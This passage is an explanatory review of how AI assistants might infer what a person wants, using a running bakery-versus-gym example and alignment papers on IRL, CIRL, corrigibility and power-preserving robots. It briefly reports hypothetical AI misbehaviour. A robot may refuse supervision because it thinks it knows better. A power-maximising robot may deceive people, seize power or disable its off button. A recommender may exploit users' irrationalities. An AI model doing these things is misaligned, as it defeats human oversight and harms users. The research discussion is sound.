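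The formula also doesn't help with r(o), the value of an outcome for its own sake. Suppose again that Karl is happier on sunny days, whatever else happens. Nothing else he wants implies this, so an observer could know every instrumental connection in his mind and still miss it. We fill such gaps by assuming that people share basic likes and dislikes. The prediction about Macron's cousin relies on this assumption as much as on instrumental connections, since all we know about the cousin's attitude to health is that the cousin is human.

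The person's beliefs are also a problem, because the impacts depend on the person's own probabilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions in new circumstances when behaviour only partly reveals the agent's model of the world. If the person's beliefs are false, the formula gives the value they attach to an outcome because of those false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's example is someone who values smoking because they think it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI system should serve that value or the one the person would have if they knew better.

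The argument is strongest for catastrophes, which is also where de Font-Reaulx most wants it to work. A flood that destroyed Karl's town would take away the bakery, the gym, his friends and his sister, so it would have very low value to him under all three interpretations, unless he valued floods extremely highly for their own sake. When an outcome would help one of Karl's possible goals at the expense of another, we can use the structure only to work out how much he would value the outcome if he had a given goal.

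### Which mechanism is the mistake

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the MetaEthical.AI project, which assumes an AI system with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. The system looks for a decision procedure that has the same causal structure as a person's brain and summarises the person's behaviour as briefly as possible while "maximizing charity", a version of Davidson's principle. The project therefore still relies on a normative assumption, although some people hope that complete knowledge of the brain would make such assumptions unnecessary.

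In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, the project's author replies to doubters that a physical state is a belief or desire if it plays the right role. A commenter accepts that one account of a brain may be better than another, but asks who it is better for. A being like Dennett's Martian, which could predict Karl's behavior from physics, would have to judge the account by our standards. The author seems right that there are facts about which roles the states in Karl's brain play. But someone has to decide which role makes a state a goal, and that role includes what the state does when nothing goes wrong.

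How much this matters depends on what is wrong with Karl's evenings. If he is mistaken about the opening hours, a good enough scan could show it. We would have to assume that a state is a belief about the hours if it formed when he read the old timetable and now keeps him from setting out after seven, but few people would dispute that. A scan could also show that he is planning an evening at the bakery while he says he is going to the gym.

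When someone is weak-willed, two interpreters can agree about every neuron in his brain and still disagree about what he wants. Suppose one circuit in Karl's brain ranks his options by their effects over the coming months and ranks the gym highest. Another responds to the smell of pastry and usually determines what he does. One interpreter says that Karl wants to be fit and that the second circuit interferes. The other says that he wants pastry and that the first circuit is a habit of worrying he picked up from his sister.

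We could adopt a rule that a person's goals are in whichever circuit changes more slowly, or in whichever one he sides with when he thinks it over. Either rule might be sensible, but it would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, applied to the brain instead of behaviour. Internal facts therefore reduce the need for such assumptions but don't remove it. We can check the manufacturer's specification to find out which of the calculator's states are faults, but there is no such specification for Karl.

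## How a system should act when several interpretations survive

An assistant may have to act before anyone determines what Karl wants, and there may be no fact about what he wants. Suppose that, based on its evidence, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Karl wants pastry" and 0.4 to "Karl wants fitness". The fitness interpretation covers both weak will and the false belief about the hours. This evening the assistant can order him a pastry, book him a gym session, or keep both options open with some extra effort. The table shows how much each action is worth to Karl, with doing nothing worth 0. Regret is again how much less an action is worth than the best one available.

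| | Order pastry | Book the gym | Keep both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if Karl wants pastry | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Value if Karl wants fitness | −20 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected value | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value with the fitness row tripled | −18 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Worst regret | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Worst regret with the fitness row tripled | 90 | 15 | 18 |

### The most probable interpretation

The simplest rule is to act on the most probable interpretation, so the assistant orders pastry. This has the lowest expected value of the three actions, because the rule doesn't account for how much Karl loses if he wants fitness. People often follow the same rule, as when a waiter who is fairly sure he heard "tea" brings tea, but in that case a mistake does little harm.

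The rule's result also depends on how finely we divide the interpretations. If we split "Karl wants pastry" into wanting the taste (0.35) and wanting the company at the bakery (0.25), fitness becomes the most probable interpretation and the assistant books the gym, although we have learned nothing new about Karl.

Many IRL methods are riskier because they pick any one of the rewards that fit a person's behaviour and act on it in new surroundings. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these methods "best-case" because they work if the chosen reward happens to be the right one.

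### Expected value and the scale problem

Maximising expected value accounts for both the probabilities and the stakes. With the original numbers, the assistant keeps both options available, which seems sensible.

Karl's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of his rewards. This doesn't matter within one interpretation, because tripling every value leaves the best action best. But if we triple only the fitness values, the gym comes out best with 9, and Karl's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer the original numbers. Adding a constant to every value in one interpretation doesn't affect which action is best, because it raises every action's expected value equally.

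An interpretation's probability and scale affect the choice only through their product. Tripling the fitness values therefore has the same effect as changing the odds from 3:2 in favour of pastry to 2:1 in favour of fitness. An interpreter could carefully choose a reasonable prior and then cancel its effect by her choice of units.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider the same problem for a machine unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second theory's larger numbers give it far too much influence. They think a theory's influence should depend on how probable we consider it, not on its units.

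One of their methods subtracts the average from each theory's values, then divides by their standard deviation. For Karl's three actions, this gives 0.28 for keeping both available, 0.13 for pastry and −0.41 for the gym, and tripling the fitness values makes no difference. But options that the assistant would never choose can affect the result. Suppose it could also cancel Karl's gym membership, which is worth 3 if he wants pastry and −50 if he wants fitness. The −50 increases the standard deviation of the fitness values, so the other differences between them count for less. Ordering pastry then scores highest, with 0.69 against 0.42 for keeping both available.

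Ecoffet and Lehman's other method gives each theory a budget of votes to spend on actions. In their tests, it handled irrelevant options better. However, it can ignore how much is at stake, and it can reject a compromise, such as keeping both options available, because no theory ranks it first.

We could instead use something Karl values equally under both interpretations, such as £20, as the unit. This is still an assumption, but it seems safer than assuming two different people value £20 equally, because Karl has the same bills to pay whether he wants pastry or fitness. The assistant would still have to work out how many pounds a gym session is worth to him, and the health-club members who overpaid for their visits show that what people spend can reflect their mistakes.

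### Averaging over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli ask what an assistant should do if it has no information beyond a person's behaviour. It can't weight all the compatible rewards equally, because they can be arbitrarily large. Earlier researchers gave equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more probable than others before anyone observes the person.

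They design priors without this bias and calculate the average compatible reward exactly. If the person is optimal, then in the situations the person visits, the average reward is 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for any other. This is the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. If Karl is Boltzmann-rational, the average is equivalent to the pastry reward, so the assistant would expect him to stay at the bakery after his friends leave.

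In familiar surroundings, the best policy under the average reward is also best under the person's true reward, provided the assumed model of the person is right. In new surroundings, the average reward mostly leads to imitation. When Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on small grids where the arrow actions had reversed their effects, the resulting policies largely tried to repeat what the person had done before. We should expect this, because an assistant that does not favour any explanation of a person's behaviour has little besides that behaviour to guide it.

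### Limiting the worst regret

A cautious assistant could choose the action whose worst-case regret is smallest. This rule needs no probabilities, which helps if nobody trusts the prior. With the original numbers, the assistant keeps both available, because Karl can then lose at most 6.

This rule has the scale problem too. If the fitness values are tripled, Karl's worst regret is 18 when the assistant keeps both available and 15 when it books the gym, so it books the gym. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst regret is infinite whatever the assistant does. Someone has to limit the rewards, and it isn't clear what bias a particular limit introduces.

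An assistant that ignores probabilities also gives far-fetched interpretations as much weight as likely ones. If it includes the reversed Karl, who hates whatever he seems to want, it will protect him as carefully as it protects the ordinary Karl. It therefore needs some prior, at least to decide which interpretations to leave out.

### Acting where the interpretations agree

Lewis suggested keeping only what tied interpretations agree on. His suggestion was about Karl's attitudes, but it is easy to turn into a rule for action. The assistant takes an action only if it is better than doing nothing under every surviving interpretation. Keeping both options available passes this test, but ordering pastry and booking the gym each fail.

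The rule doesn't need probabilities. It doesn't need a common scale either, because 4 is still positive when tripled. The rule also makes sense if Karl's goal is indeterminate. In that case 0.6 doesn't describe any fact about what he wants, and it is hard to see why the assistant should use it to calculate an average.

The main objection is that the assistant may hardly ever act. Karl's behaviour is compatible with every reward function and its opposite, and any action that is better than doing nothing under one is worse under the other. The assistant therefore needs a shortlist of interpretations, and adding one more can block an action that would help Karl a great deal. "Doing nothing" can also be ambiguous. If the assistant orders a pastry every evening, doing nothing could mean leaving the order in place or not placing one.

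Lewis's more daring suggestion implies that Karl wants both pastry and fitness. That may well be true, but the assistant would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Asking Karl

The assistant can also ask Karl. Suppose asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. If Karl answers truthfully, the assistant can choose the best action under either interpretation, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If he always says "gym" and the assistant believes him, it books the gym, which is worth 1 on average, so asking is worth 1 − 1 = 0. It would have done better to keep both available without asking.

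Suppose Karl answers truthfully if he wants fitness, but if he wants pastry, he says "gym" for show with probability s. Asking and then obeying him is worth 9 − 9s, which beats keeping both options available only if s is below 5/9. An assistant that knows s can do a little better by keeping both available when Karl says "gym" if s is above 0.44, and by not asking at all if s is above 0.72. So even if it can ask, the assistant needs a model of how Karl's answers can be wrong.

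Truthful answers do largely solve the scale problem. Asking remains the best choice unless we multiply the fitness values by more than 21 or divide them by more than about 19. (The cost of asking falls on Karl, so we rescale it too.)

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of interaction as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the person a reason to teach it.

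In one example, a woman wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did the same with the robot watching, it would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by choosing an action that is slightly worse in itself, so an observer who assumed she was pursuing her goal efficiently would misread her.

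Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, which is the expected-value rule again. The rule works for paperclips and staples because θ and 1 − θ put all the possible rewards on one scale. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which studies how a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds, also sets the scale in advance by keeping every reward between 0 and 1.

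These results assume a lot about the person. The best strategies in the 2016 paper require the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute solutions and drops the requirement that the person be rational. The robot then needs some other model of how the person chooses.

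### When deferring is not enough

An assistant could go further and let Karl overrule it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot in their model always accepts supervision from a rational person. If the person is only boundedly rational, it does so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. A robot with a single best guess may conclude that it knows better than the person what they want.

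Uncertainty doesn't help if the system isn't considering the right answer. Hadfield-Menell shows in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that if a robot's model leaves out something a person cares about, the robot may go on making mistakes indefinitely. For example, an assistant that asks Karl only "pastry or fitness?" may never find out that he counts his walk to the bakery as exercise.

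Karl may also be unable to rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently each time and so look irrational. An assistant would treat this variation as noise around a hidden preference. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that if values are incommensurable, the "true utility function" an assistant tries to estimate does not exist. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare the options. This seems a clear improvement, although if Karl gives that answer, the assistant still has to decide what to do about dinner that evening.

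### Reading actions as messages

Sometimes a person can't correct a robot even by acting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) imagine a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

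Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary goal inference reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would do this half the time, because the last two blocks could go on in either order. The probability of the low shape therefore rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

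and the robot puts the last block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person had put the third block on top, the low shape would already have been impossible. So no move by the person can produce the low shape, and the same is true whenever its initial probability is below 1/3.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chose the move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made this clear by placing a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. If both players are fully rational, the robot becomes certain after one move. The method is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

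The robot may mistake an action for a message. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that communication strategies can do arbitrarily badly if the person's encoding doesn't match the robot's decoding. Karl's breakfast announcement may be for his sister, but an assistant that takes it as an instruction will keep booking the gym. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot of this kind gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is an advantage once people know which signals the robot responds to.

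### Keeping options open

If an assistant can't tell what Karl wants, it could try to make sure that he can get whatever he wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals. It tries to increase their power, which for one person is roughly

log₂ of the sum of V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they had it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over gambles.

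Suppose Karl's only possible goals for the evening are eating a pastry and going to the gym. If he can be sure of achieving whichever one he chooses, his power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the assistant commits him to the pastry, his power falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The assistant therefore keeps both options available without guessing which he wants.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. They expect such a robot to make its behaviour easy to control, for example by offering labelled buttons, and to avoid overwhelming people with choices.

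The robot still needs to know how well people pursue their goals. If Karl wants to go to the gym but gets there only one evening in ten when the bakery is open, keeping both the gym and the bakery available gives him log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 0.01 bits, which is hardly better than ordering the pastry. Whether he really has both options therefore depends on the same model of his weak will that makes his goals hard to infer.

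Somebody also has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If each of the bakery's 30 kinds of pastry counts as one goal and the gym counts as one, and Karl can reliably get any of them, closing the gym reduces his power by about 0.05 bits and closing the bakery reduces it by nearly 5. The formula puts all goals on the same scale by treating them as equally important, so a choice between two kinds of bun can count for as much as a choice between health and illness.

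Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve their goals, gain more power than the people it was helping, or disable its own off button because people would have less power without its help. They call for independent testing of the whole approach.

### Letting deliberation decide

Christiano's essay on amplification describes an idealised version of the deliberation that he prefers to goal inference. The first policy is what a person can do in one day with ordinary tools. In each later round, the person can also consult copies of the policy from the previous round. Under some assumptions, the policies converge on a fixed policy. Nobody could compute this policy, but we can define it entirely in terms of the person's own behaviour.

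The process could correct some mistakes without anyone labelling them as mistakes. If Karl has the gym's opening hours wrong, one copy can look them up and tell the others. No one has to decide in advance whether he spends his evenings at the bakery because of a false belief or because he loves pastry.

Weak will is a harder case because what copies of Karl recommend may depend on when they deliberate. Copies who deliberate at breakfast will probably recommend the gym, while copies who deliberate at half past seven, when they can smell pastry, may recommend the bakery. We could let the breakfast copies decide because they are calmer, or have the two groups debate, but either way we are choosing which deliberation counts. We can't avoid that choice by leaving it to Karl, because we would still have to decide when to ask him.

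Christiano himself says that the amplification problem may only restate the original problem, and that some abilities may be out of reach. His example is a good textbook on general relativity. If the person has never encountered calculus and each copy lasts only a day, perhaps no single copy could understand the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies.

The proposal still seems to make some progress, because people who disagree about what Karl wants might agree on a fair way for him to think it over. But preferring one way of thinking to another is a normative assumption.

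### Judging by Karl's own beliefs and values

In *Policy Alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski tries to avoid separating beliefs from values. The usual plan is to learn a person's values and combine them with the machine's own, better beliefs. Demski would instead have the machine do what the person would want, judged by the person's beliefs and values together.

This solves the problem with Karl's rent, where the original and revised numbers fitted his preferences equally well but gave opposite advice about a fixed-rent offer. Under Demski's proposal, the assistant asks whether Karl would approve of a policy of turning the offer down after seeing such a forecast. Suppose Karl thinks the forecast would appear 80 per cent of the time if his rent were going to fall and 40 per cent of the time if it were going to rise. With the original numbers, the policy is worth

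0.3 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.24

and with the revised numbers it is worth

0.45 × 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.15 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.24

A fixed rent is worth 0 on both, so the assistant turns the offer down without having to find out which set is right.

Demski's proposal also restrains a machine that disagrees with the people it serves. Suppose the machine thinks a plan would be excellent by their values, but they expect a disaster and there is no time to settle the question. A machine that uses their values and its own beliefs would go ahead, but one that follows Demski's proposal would not.

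A commenter objects that an assistant which knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if the person would disapprove. Demski replies that the assistant will buy the ticket if the person trusts its judgement about lottery tickets, and that people have good reason not to want a machine to act on beliefs they consider unreliable. The reply is persuasive when the distrust is reasonable, but unreasonable distrust can also prevent the assistant from helping. If Karl wrongly believes the gym shuts at seven, and is so sure that he wouldn't believe the gym's own website, his assistant will never book him a session at eight.

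Demski's approach doesn't require the machine to separate a person's beliefs from their values, but it must still separate both from errors. He concedes that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the machine has to work out which parts are real and which are irrational. If Karl is weak-willed, it must also decide whether to judge by his morning values or his evening ones.

### The danger of knowing someone's weaknesses

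Nearly all these approaches work better if the assistant understands Karl's mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) that this knowledge is dangerous. They simulate a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that may match a user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that may exploit the user's irrationalities. A close match on either set makes the user more likely to watch to the end, but only a match on preferences makes the video worth watching.

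A system that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise completed videos got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos. Its users were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of about −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but the average value was about +3.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values. In the simulation, a system that starts out knowing only a user's preferences does the least harm. But as it learns the user's irrationalities from what they watch, its recommendations become worse for them. Limiting what a system knows at the start therefore only delays the harm if the system has the wrong objective.

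The warning still matters, because a system can't correct people's mistakes without learning how they make them. An assistant that knows Karl gives in at 7:30 can arrange for a friend to meet him at the gym at 7:00. The bakery could use the same information to send him a discount at 7:25.
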